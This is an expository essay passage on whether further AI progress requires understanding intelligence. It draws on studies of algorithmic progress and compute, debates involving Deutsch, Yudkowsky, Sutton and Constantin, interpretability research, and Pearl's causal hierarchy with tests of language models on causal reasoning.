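### What these studies count as ideas

In studies that compare released models, "algorithmic progress" means any improvement not explained by compute or the amount of data. Much of this improvement may come from better training text. To test this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired the published model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with the public text collections from each of those years. They trained each pairing with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and compared the scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor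 of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, a trained classifier selected the pages most likely to improve a model.

Small networks may benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Patel and Han also think saving compute was not the main purpose of the new designs. In very large networks, gradients can become too large or too small to be useful, and the chips can run out of memory. Much design research went into preventing these failures so that developers could use more compute. A study that measures savings at a fixed, small scale misses almost all of the benefit of this work.

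None of these studies measures understanding in McCarthy's sense. Filtering web pages and keeping gradients stable are engineering ideas that people found mostly by trial and error. Even the transformer, the most valuable idea on the list, came from engineers who wanted a translation system that trained quickly on parallel hardware. So even if better methods account for a large share of past progress, that doesn't support the claim that further progress requires a theory of intelligence. A small share wouldn't refute the claim either, because a theory nobody has found yet can't have contributed to past progress.

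### Discovering a method takes compute

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight graphics processors. That was little compute by 2017 standards, but a Cray-1 running at top speed would have needed about 8,000 years. So someone who had thought of the transformer in the 1970s could not have run the experiments that showed its value.

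A quarter of the 36 innovations took hardly any compute, because they produce the same result more efficiently and can be checked without a full training run. For the others, the compute used in the experiments rose about 2.5-fold per year. Half of all 36 would still have been possible if no project could use more compute than was used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow the discovery of new methods dramatically.

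Gundlach and colleagues are less optimistic, because an idea that is very valuable at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. The two studies differ partly because Barnett counts every innovation equally, although the transformer may be worth more than dozens of the others. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests at larger scale, so discovery took more compute than they show. The transformer took less compute to develop than many of the others, but finding out how good it was took much more compute than inventing it.

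### Estimating the elasticity

The elasticity of substitution describes what would happen if only one input grew, which we cannot learn from past shares. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the laboratories responded by buying much more compute per researcher, that suggests compute can easily replace research effort. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that neither input is a bottleneck.

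They also tried a version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments about as large as the best current models. The estimated elasticity was then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make compute a very tight bottleneck.

An invented example shows how the same behaviour can lead to both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories buy 380 times as much of it per researcher. This implies an elasticity of 2.58, because 10^2.58 is about 380. But suppose the largest models also need 380 times as much compute as before. Each full-size experiment then costs 38 times as much relative to wages, and laboratories still run the same number per researcher. They have not replaced experiments with research effort despite the higher price,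 which implies an elasticity of zero.

Which version is right depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones, and the data cannot show whether they can. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of full-size experiments the same for every laboratory in every year, so the estimate near zero is particularly weak evidence. The ratio is also disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

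Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence on the elasticity inconclusive and suggest how laboratories could improve it. The best test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper test would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, the elasticity would be low.

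### How laboratories explain their own gains

AI systems now do some of the research, so the elasticity also affects how quickly AI could improve AI. If it is high, better models can do more research on the same chips, which leads to still better models. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute limits this cycle, unless each discovery makes the next one easier. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said that limits on both inputs were slowing the field, citing shortages of memory chips and a decline in openly published research (Albergotti, 2026, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*).

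Google DeepMind has since given two different accounts of its own gains. In October, its safety report on a new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research from start to finish. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an internal index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis's successor, told the Financial Times that advances in AI self-improvement were behind the faster development of the company's models. He also named computing infrastructure and custom chips among its advantages, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

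The two accounts could both be true, since Google released further models between them. But the October report gives measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave none and has a commercial interest in the claim. The report also suggests why AI help might not yet show up in the overall trend. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed human work, and people were still essential for choosing research directions and designing experiments. The economic model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks that only people can do slow the rest.

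A rough calculation from September by Cunningham and colleagues fits the October report better. They measured AI abilities with an Epoch AI index. For progress to keep accelerating without more staff or compute, each one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that each point had raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents arrived, and noted that this effect was increasing. The estimate is based largely on engineers' own reports of their productivity gains.

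Even this help uses compute, because the models that do the research run on the same kind of chips as the experiments. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement, wrote that the cycle speeds up when the team that fine-tunes a model asks for time on Argon instead of raw chips. A team that asks for this expects more from extra research effort than from extra experiments, at least for now.

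## What it would mean to understand intelligence

None of the studies of past progress measured understanding in McCarthy's sense, and it is hard to say what such a study would measure. People who say that an understanding of intelligence is missing can mean at least four things. Addition makes a simpler example. If everyone could add but nobody knew how, we might lack any of the following:

1. A theory of addition, meaning a definition that covers all numbers.
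2. Knowledge of a mechanism, such as adding column by column and carrying the 1.
3. Training knowledge, meaning which networks, examples and settings produce a machine that adds correctly.
4. The ability to read a finished machine, which means looking inside one that adds and working out how it does so.

The understanding argument holds only if general intelligence requires at least one of these and we don't have it.

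### A theory of what intelligence is

The physicist David Deutsch made the boldest case for needing a theory, in an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in shortened form. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can reproduce anything that physical objects do. Brains are physical objects, so general intelligence on a computer is possible.
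2. People differ from everything else we know of because they create new explanations, by guessing and then criticising their guesses.
3. Nobody can program this ability without knowing what it is. That takes Karl Popper's philosophy of knowledge, which few people understand well enough to apply.
4. The problem therefore belongs to philosophy, and not to computer science or the study of the brain.

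Deutsch thought that a single idea might be missing from our understanding of general intelligence. He reasoned that humans have this ability and apes lack it, so the information for it must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

Those differences are few only in comparison with the whole genome. They include about 35 million single-letter changes, and although most of these probably have no effect, nobody knows how many matter. A participant in the forum discussion *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* raised a more basic objection. Suppose intelligence takes four components and chimpanzees have three. The fourth would explain why we are cleverer than chimpanzees, but a programmer starting from nothing would need all four.

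Deutsch also denied that a machine could get explanations by extrapolating from data. On thousands of days he had seen the year begin with 19, and he was not surprised when it began with 20. Others in the discussion answered that a theory of learning from data can handle this case. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed considering every computer program that reproduces the data so far and giving each one a weight:

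weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

The prediction is a weighted vote among programs. To predict the next year, one program might count upwards, while another always prints 19 first and changes only the last two digits. Both match the years 1900 to 1999, but if the counting program is 10 bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method, because no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will ever produce an output. Deutsch would not call it a theory of intelligence, since he thinks prediction is only a tiny part of thinking. But it is a precise theory of ideal prediction, and in sixty years no one has learned from it how to build an intelligent machine, so having a theory may not be enough to build one.

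It isn't strictly necessary either, because evolution produced human minds without one. But evolution needed far more computation than engineers will ever have, so the practical question is how much it had to build into the brain. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, while the brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections. That is about 17,000 connections per bit, so the genome cannot list them individually.

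*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* concludes from such figures that nearly all mental abilities come from a general learning method, which evolution repeated across the brain. It cites an experiment from 2000 in which Jitendra Sharma and colleagues rewired ferrets so that signals from the eyes reached the region that normally handles hearing. The region developed detectors typical of the visual system, and the ferrets could see with it, though less well than normal. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* argues from the same genome that the brain's design probably reflects hundreds of millions of decisions that evolution has refined, and that current AI designs surely contain far fewer. The two papers can both be right, because a few hundred million bits are very little compared with what a person learns but a lot compared with the program that defines a transformer.

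In recent years Deutsch's supporters have used the argument against language models. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* states that we cannot program the ability to create explanations until we understand how people do it. But nobody programs a language model's abilities directly, so this leaves open whether training could produce that ability.

Deutsch has accepted a test of general intelligence that doesn't depend on how the machine was made. He met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Altman asked about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had found the answer. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch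 agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. If ordinary training produced such a model, its builders would, by this test, have created general intelligence without the philosophy he called a prerequisite in 2012.

### How particular abilities work

The addition example comes from Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007). In a world where nobody knows how addition works, experts type sums into calculators one at a time, and the machines fail on any sum outside the list. Commentators suggest storing more sums, letting the machine read them on the web, evolving a calculator, waiting for computers as powerful as the brain, or training a neural network without knowing how it will add. None of them tries to find out what they are missing. Yudkowsky wrote that trying to work around one's own ignorance in this way never works. His example of a real insight was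 Judea Pearl's work on Bayesian networks, which replaced dozens of awkward logics that people had kept patching. Those logics poorly handled cases such as a burglar alarm going off, where a burglary seems likely until one learns of a small earthquake near the home (the same pattern as the wet pavement and the sprinkler). In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights.

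Minsky made a related complaint in 2006 at a Dartmouth College conference, fifty years after the meeting there that gave AI its name. He said that too many researchers did what was popular and published only their successes, and that AI could not be a science until researchers published their failures too.

*The world where LLMs are possible* (2023) says that Yudkowsky's parable "aged not so well". Developers trained neural networks on text from the web without knowing how they would do arithmetic, and the networks learned to add. A commenter on the post defended the parable, replying that it was about removing confusion and that a network that can add does not explain addition. That is true, but Yudkowsky also predicted that the workarounds would fail, and two of the ones he mocked succeeded when combined.

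#### Constantin's argument about concepts

Constantin set out a more detailed case in 2017:

1. General intelligence needs general statements, such as "all men are mortal", and it needs concepts, such as "man", to make them with.
2. A concept is more than a cluster of similar pictures, because it has to survive a change in the raw data, for instance from small images to larger ones.
3. Nobody knows how to give Bayesian networks such concepts and statements in a coherent and general way.
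4. A neural network is a restricted version of a probabilistic model. A full Bayesian treatment would keep a probability distribution over all possible weights, while gradient descent settles on a single set.
5. So nobody knows how to give concepts to neural networks either. The networks would have to find them unaided.

Constantin doubted that they would. Networks were good at recognising images, but their designers had known a lot about vision, including that natural pictures are mostly smooth.

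The fourth step limits what people can design by hand but implies little about what training can find. Constantin also made an exception for efficiency and scale, since neural networks can be much larger and faster than Bayesian ones, and most of the later progress came from those two advantages. There is now some direct evidence about concepts. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had the language model Claude complete "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same internal patterns, for smallness and for opposites, were active in all three languages, even though the raw data had changed completely. That is close to what Constantin required of a concept. AI systems also now write computer-checked proofs that are full of general statements.

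She was right that strong AI was very unlikely to arrive without more advances the size of LSTMs and convolutional networks, which she considered minor. One such advance, the transformer, appeared four months later.

By about 2024, in *Rethinking AI*, Constantin had come to expect that the industry would eventually build minds as fully intelligent as ours. Much of this change concerned money and people. She had assumed that nobody would pay for an approach outside the mainstream, but investors then put $675 million into one company making AI-driven robots. She still thought that "blind" scaling had limits, but now expected someone to find and fund whatever was needed next. She still believed that mastering the physical world takes physical experiments, and that the models of the time lacked some form of agency that people and other mammals have.

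#### Copying the brain

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought the software would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch, and that all three were unlikely by then. They said brain science in particular faced a "complexity brake", because each discovery revealed that the next level was more complicated. AI Impacts objected that without some measure of progress, nobody could tell whether it was too slow to meet a particular date.

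Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's answer, quoted in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, was that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Research on a small worm supported them. Biologists had mapped its 302 neurons by 1986, but in 2011 nobody could yet reproduce its behaviour from the map, which doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. Their doubts about building something from scratch looked much weaker after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

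#### The bitter lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that researchers should stop building their knowledge of mechanisms into machines. He drew this from four cases:

- In chess, researchers had tried to capture how good players understand the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, with search combined with learning from self-play.
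- In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Neural networks, with even less built-in knowledge, later did better still.
- In vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first but later slowed progress, while computation kept getting cheaper. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex" and that we should build in only the methods that can discover those contents.

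These examples also relied on knowledge that people had built in. The chess machine's designers gave it about 8,000 features for judging positions. Days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that people had also built knowledge of pictures into the convolutional networks used in vision. The next year, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues classified pictures with a transformer that had almost none of this knowledge. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on 1.3 million pictures, and better when trained on 300 million. This is some evidence that knowledge of a mechanism can make up for a shortage of data, and becomes less useful as data increases.

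DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson but asks where it stops applying. The boundary may be where success becomes hard to check. In Sutton's four cases, a program can easily and reliably check whether it has won a game, transcribed a sentence or labelled a picture correctly, but nobody has an equally good check for whether a scientific question is worth asking.

Sutton doesn't think language models clearly support his position. In a September 2025 interview, he said that they exploit massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

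### What trial and error can achieve

AI builders need to know how to train their systems, and they learn most of this by trial and error. Both sides have used the history of flight to argue about how far trial and error can go. Moravec thought that anything would fly with enough power, while Allen and Greaves used birds to argue that flight takes understanding.

The Wright brothers calculated the lift of a wing with a formula that earlier experimenters had used:

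lift = k × area × speed² × C

Here k is a constant for air and C depends on the shape and angle of the wing. Their early gliders produced much less lift than the formula predicted. They worked out that k should be about 0.0033 rather than the accepted 0.005, which had overstated lift by about half. In late 1901 they measured C for as many as 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel, and two years later they made their first powered flight. Theories that could calculate C from the shape of a wing came into use only afterwards.

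The Wrights had good measurements, but no theory of lift and no very powerful engine. Scaling laws are similar to those measurements, since researchers can use them to make useful predictions that nobody can fully explain. The comparison fails in one respect, because people disagree about what would count as general intelligence, whereas anyone can see whether an aeroplane flies.

Constantin preferred to compare AI with drug discovery, where larger screening programmes have not reliably produced more drugs. For example, if one compound in 100,000 works and the test wrongly picks out 1% of the others, a screen of a million compounds would find 10 useful ones among about 10,000 false leads. Screening ten times as many compounds would multiply both numbers by ten, and each lead can take years to check. By contrast, a language model gets an immediate measure of its error on every token, and the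 gradient shows which way to change each weight. The comparison is therefore weak for predicting text, though it fits better where results come slowly, as in biology.

Drug development is also weak support for the argument that understanding is the limit. Constantin noted that more knowledge of molecular biology had not reliably led to more drugs either, and drug makers sold aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it works.

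#### How much understanding compute can replace

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that builders who know more about cognition need less compute to build a general intelligence, a trade-off the parable had left out. More compute lets them search through more possible programs and accept less efficient ones. He thought that builders who understood cognition well enough could make a mind that needs fewer operations than the brain, partly because neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second. The brain therefore cannot carry out long chains of steps quickly and has to do an enormous number of things at once.

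Nobody knows how much computation general intelligence would require at any given level of knowledge about how to build it. Suppose developers can use 10²⁷ FLOP today, this grows fourfold a year, and better methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. The gap then shrinks twelvefold a year. If the requirement is now 10³⁰ FLOP, developers reach it in under three years, but if it is 10³⁶, they need more than eight.

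Yudkowsky used this point against Ajeya Cotra's attempt to estimate the requirement from biology. Scott Alexander (2026) finds in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra was right about scaling, but that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible. Uncertainty about the requirement was a good reason to distrust the date, but not to expect AI to take longer.

Even if some large idea is missing, it could arrive soon. Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb for how long something will last when we know only how long it has lasted so far:

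chance of waiting longer than t = T / (T + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so T is 9. The rule gives an even chance that the next idea of that importance will come within nine years, and a 25% chance that it will come within three. These estimates are very rough because the rule uses no information about what the idea might be. Still, a missing idea does not prove that general intelligence is far away, though people often assume it does.

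### Reading a finished network

Developers have built their most capable systems without being able to interpret them. Emmanuel Ameisen, who studies the inside of language models at Anthropic, explains in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* (2025) that developers almost grow such a model instead of writing it like a program, and then have to study it much as a biologist studies a mouse. Thomas Fel, who works on vision models, prefers "glass box" to "black box" in Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’* because every number can be inspected, but he adds that "we just don't know what it means yet".

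Small networks have given up some of their secrets. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add on a clock face with 113 hours. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a rule from trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

Nobody had designed or expected this method. In this case, training produced the mechanism first and people understood it later, the reverse of the order Yudkowsky's parable recommends.

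Large networks are much harder to understand. Alexander (2026), in *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, describes how researchers first looked for single neurons that stood for single concepts and then, in 2023, had more success with combinations of neurons. Even a small network can represent a great deal this way, because 512 neurons can form 130,816 pairs and over 22 million triples. Researchers trained other networks to find the meaningful combinations, and in a small model they found a combination that seemed to stand for God.

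By 2024 and 2025, researchers had found problems with this approach. Different teams produced different maps of the same model. The combination thought to represent God could also respond to vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to God. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods, the simplest of which is a linear probe. To detect text about cats, a researcher averages the neurons' activity over many texts about cats, then checks how closely the activity for a new text points in the same direction.

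Lindsey and colleagues had partial success with Claude in 2025. They found that it adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the standard method taught in school. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

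The most hopeful recent result concerns GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019 with 307,200 neurons. In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, Nick Cammarata was working there and could interpret only 1.7% of these neurons. In October 2026, now at the company Goodfire and using modern AI tools, he reported that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. He argued that many neurons had looked meaningless because people had guessed the wrong concept. For example, one neuron in an image model detects pointed things. It responds to foxes' faces, cats' faces, the fronts of cars and pool tables, but not to snail shells. Its responses seem arbitrary if one notices only the foxes and cars.

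With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether a neuron's main meaning describes what it does. Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, doubts that anyone can guarantee a complete account, because a neuron may do something quite different when combined with others. The largest current models have millions of neurons, and it is too early to tell whether Cammarata's approach will work on them.

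## Whether causal models are the missing ingredient

Judea Pearl thinks AI lacks a model of cause and effect, which is a more specific claim than many people make when they say it lacks an idea, and a theorem supports it. After developing Bayesian networks, he came to think that neither they nor neural networks were enough, because they capture which things go together but not what causes what. The arrows in a Bayesian network need not run from cause to effect. For example, we can reverse the arrow between a storm and a falling barometer, recalculate the probability tables and get the same joint distribution, even though pushing the needle down does not cause a storm.

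Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) quotes Pearl's best-known remark, that deep learning's achievements "amount to just curve fitting". In the same interview, Pearl said he was very impressed that curve fitting had solved so many problems.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions into three levels:

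1. Seeing: what does a symptom tell us about a disease?
2. Doing: what will happen if we ban cigarettes?
3. Imagining: would my headache have gone away without the aspirin?

Answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. Pearl argued that learning machines only fit observed data, which keeps them on the first level whatever measure of error they minimise. Human-level intelligence needs the other two levels, so the machines need a causal model. Pearl expected people to program such models within about ten years, and machines to form and test their own after that.

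A causal model has a rule for how each variable gets its value. The do-operator, written do(x), replaces the rule for one variable with a fixed value and leaves all the other rules alone. Suppose two coins always agree, and each shows heads half the time. Two models fit:

- Someone tosses the first coin and sets the second to match it.
- Someone tosses a hidden third coin and sets both of the others to match it.

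Both models give two heads with probability 0.5 and two tails with probability 0.5, so no number of observations can tell them apart. In either one, seeing heads on the first coin makes heads on the second certain. But now we force the first coin to heads. In the first model the second coin still copies it:

P(second is heads | do(first is heads)) = 1

In the second model, the second coin copies the hidden one, which is still as likely to show tails as heads, so the probability is 0.5.

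The third level needs more than experiments. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the treated patients and half the untreated patients recover, and the rest die. The results would be the same whether the drug did nothing or cured everyone who would otherwise have died and killed everyone else. A treated patient who died would have lived without the drug only in the second case.

#### What a causal model adds to the data

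With the right assumptions, observations can answer a question about doing. Imagine hospital records in which half the patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to those:

| Patients | Share given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Overall, 58% of treated patients recover and 72% of untreated ones, so the drug seems harmful. If severity is the only thing that affects both the treatment and the recovery, we should instead weight the two groups by their share of all patients:

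P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

The same sum without the drug gives 0.60, so the drug helps. But if "severe" were a side effect that doctors recorded after a treatment given at random, the first comparison would be right and the drug would do harm. The table is the same in both cases. Pearl points out that for a graph of this shape, the assumption cannot be tested from the data, so it has to come from another source.

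### What the hierarchy theorem rules out

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates a theorem that Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved about the three levels: for almost every causal model, there is another that matches it on everything at a lower level but differs on something at a higher one.

Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved a version for neural networks in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They built causal models whose rules are neural networks, and showed that such a model can exactly represent any causal model (with finitely many possible values) on all three levels. However, training it to match observations almost never determines what it will predict about interventions. The limit is missing information, so neither unlimited compute nor more observations of the same kind would remove it. This makes the theorem different from the proofs that training or inference is slow.

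Observations can still narrow down the answer to a causal question. In the coin example, the probability must be at least 0.5, because the first coin would have shown heads half the time anyway, and forcing it then changes nothing. Xia and colleagues also show how to give a network a causal graph as an inductive bias, and how to test whether the graph and the data together are enough to answer a causal question. If they are, ordinary gradient descent can estimate the answer.

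"Almost every" also leaves room for exceptions. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), observations never settle every question about interventions, but interventions can settle every counterfactual question in some models, such as those in which nothing is random. Exceptions can be negligible by a mathematical measure and still matter. For example, almost every number between 0 and 1 has an endless decimal expansion without a repeating pattern, but every reading taken from a ruler is one of the exceptions.

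A commenter on the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* suggests more detailed observation as another way out. A video of the coins might show a hand turning the second one after the first has landed. Some strange hidden cause could produce the same video, but a learner that prefers simple explanations, as Solomonoff's method does, would get this right. People probably learn much of what they know about causes this way.

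### Learning causes from text and from action

The weakest step in Pearl's argument was the claim that learning machines have only first-level data. Text contains reports of experiments, instructions, explanations and arguments about what might have happened. A model that learns to predict the sentence "when we forced the first coin to heads, the second still came up tails half the time" has second-level information, even though it did not run the experiment itself.

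Pearl accepted this in an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, where he said that the restrictions "do not hold anymore" for text. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle in which two riflemen shoot a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first had not fired. After some prompting, it answered correctly that the second rifleman's shot would have killed him. Pearl still thought that ChatGPT had no causal model, and that it would have to start from scratch on an inoculation problem with the same structure.

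Systems that act can also produce their own second-level data. Pearl put reinforcement learning at level "one and three-fourths", because a program that learns chess by playing learns the effects of its moves but can infer nothing about a move it hasn't tried. That is true of a program that keeps a separate score for every move, but chess networks routinely evaluate moves in positions they haven't encountered before. Pearl's other example is stronger. Knowing the effect of A and the effect of B doesn't tell us the effect of doing both, because the two may interact, as some medicines do.

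Andrew Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner can learn to experiment just by watching. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), they trained networks to imitate an expert in small artificial worlds. The expert changed variables to see what each one affected, then used the results to reach a goal. When the networks could act for themselves, they experimented, and they found and used causal links that never occurred in the training data. In a harder world that they saw as images, verbal explanations helped them learn the strategy. A language model trained only to predict text also applied such a strategy after reading a few examples with explanations.

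The hierarchy theorem still holds here, since the networks found the new links by carrying out a procedure they had learned, not by deducing them from observations. Lampinen and colleagues warn that learning by acting can be much more effective, and that the worlds they used were simplified.

### What an adaptable agent must know

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that if an agent copes well with change, it must have learned a causal model, however it was trained.

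We can see how the proof works by letting an agent bet on the second coin. With probability q someone forces the second coin to tails, and otherwise someone forces the first coin to heads. The agent knows q but not which of the two happened. If p is the probability that forcing the first coin to heads leads to heads on the second, the chance of heads is

(1 − q) × p

A good agent bets on heads as long as p(1 − q) is above 0.5. We can work out p by raising q gradually and noting where the agent switches to tails. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An agent that bets correctly for every q therefore acts on the right value of p, which is causal knowledge. Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of variables, and show that an agent whose choices are only nearly optimal still reveals an approximate model.

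The assumptions are demanding:

- The agent responds well to every change in a very large family, including random mixtures of changes.
- It knows which change or mixture it faces.
- Its decision affects its payoff but none of the other variables that determine the payoff. Betting on coins qualifies, but treating a patient usually does not.
- No single decision is best under all the changes.

As with the hierarchy theorem, there are rare exceptions. "Learned a causal model" means that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a graph.

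The theorem supports Pearl's view that general intelligence needs causal knowledge. It does not support the view that people have to understand causation and build it into the system, because it applies equally to an agent that learned this knowledge through gradient descent. Real systems cope with some changes and not others, so they may have only part of a causal model. A follow-up, *General agents contain world models* (2025), suggests something similar. An agent that optimizes only the immediate result of each action can be optimal without knowing how its actions change the world, and different abilities seem to require different amounts of causal knowledge.

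### Testing language models on causal questions

Early tests gave very different results depending on how much a model could infer from familiar words. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues gave GPT-4 the names of pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which causes the other. It was right about 97% of the time, while the best statistical methods, which use measurements instead of names, reached 83%. The comparison is a little unfair to the statistical methods, because the names let GPT-4 draw on common knowledge, such as the fact that it is colder higher up a mountain. Kıcıman and colleagues also found signs that GPT-4 had memorised part of the test.

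The same year, Zhijing Jin and colleagues used letters instead of familiar words in their test, Corr2Cause. Each problem lists which variables are correlated, and the model must decide whether a causal claim follows. Correlations can sometimes establish a causal claim if there are no hidden causes. For example, if A and B are unrelated but become related once we know C, as rain and the sprinkler do once we know that the pavement is wet, then C must be an effect of both. GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that counts both false alarms and missed cases, compared with 20 for random guessing. Smaller models did very well after training on such problems, but much worse when the experimenters renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

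Another of their tests, CLadder, has 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three of Pearl's levels and includes the probabilities needed to answer them. GPT-4 got 62% right, and 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of a formal causal analysis.

In 2023, Matej Zečević and colleagues summed up the sceptical reading by calling language models "causal parrots". On their account, a language model has learned which causal statements tend to occur together in text and repeats them, but can't work out new ones. A model could score well on familiar subjects by repetition alone, so to refute this account it has to do well on invented ones, where only the structure of the problem helps.

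Aniket Vashishtha and colleagues trained a small transformer, with 67 million weights, on causal chains of made-up names. It learned to judge whether one name indirectly causes another, even in longer chains and branching graphs that it had not seen in training, and did about as well as GPT-4 or better. This is evidence against any general claim that networks cannot apply a causal structure to new material.

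By 2025 the results for large models were better but uneven. Kacper Kadziolka and Saber Salehkaleybar found that models trained to reason at length did much better than earlier ones on Corr2Cause, and that splitting the problem into stages improved the results further. Hanna Dettki, Brenden Lake and colleagues compared four language models with people on problems with two possible causes and one effect, like the wet pavement. GPT-3.5 often gave nonsensical answers, but the judgements of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were often closer to the correct probabilities than people's.

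Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues had language models experiment with a machine that lights up when certain objects are on it. The models usually worked out the rule if any one of the right objects was enough, but struggled if the machine needed two at once, even when the evidence was just as good. Adults tend to make the same mistake.

The clearest remaining weakness was on the third level, counterfactuals. Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: inferring the hidden facts from what happened, changing one thing, and working out the new result. For example, suppose a program doubles its input and adds a secret number. If it returned 11 for an input of 3, the secret number is 5, so it would have returned 15 for an input of 5. Vashishtha and another group of colleagues argued in 2025 that many counterfactual tests leave out the first step and so test the second level, interventions.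 On programs that required all three steps, the accuracy of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 was 25–40% lower than on questions about interventions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train smaller models on simple problems of this kind, and these models improved on programs with a different structure and on math word problems.

The models in that experiment received no causal graph or do-operator. The training rewarded correct answers, as it does for other kinds of reasoning, and both of the large models are now more than a year old. So the weakness was real, but training seems able to reduce it.

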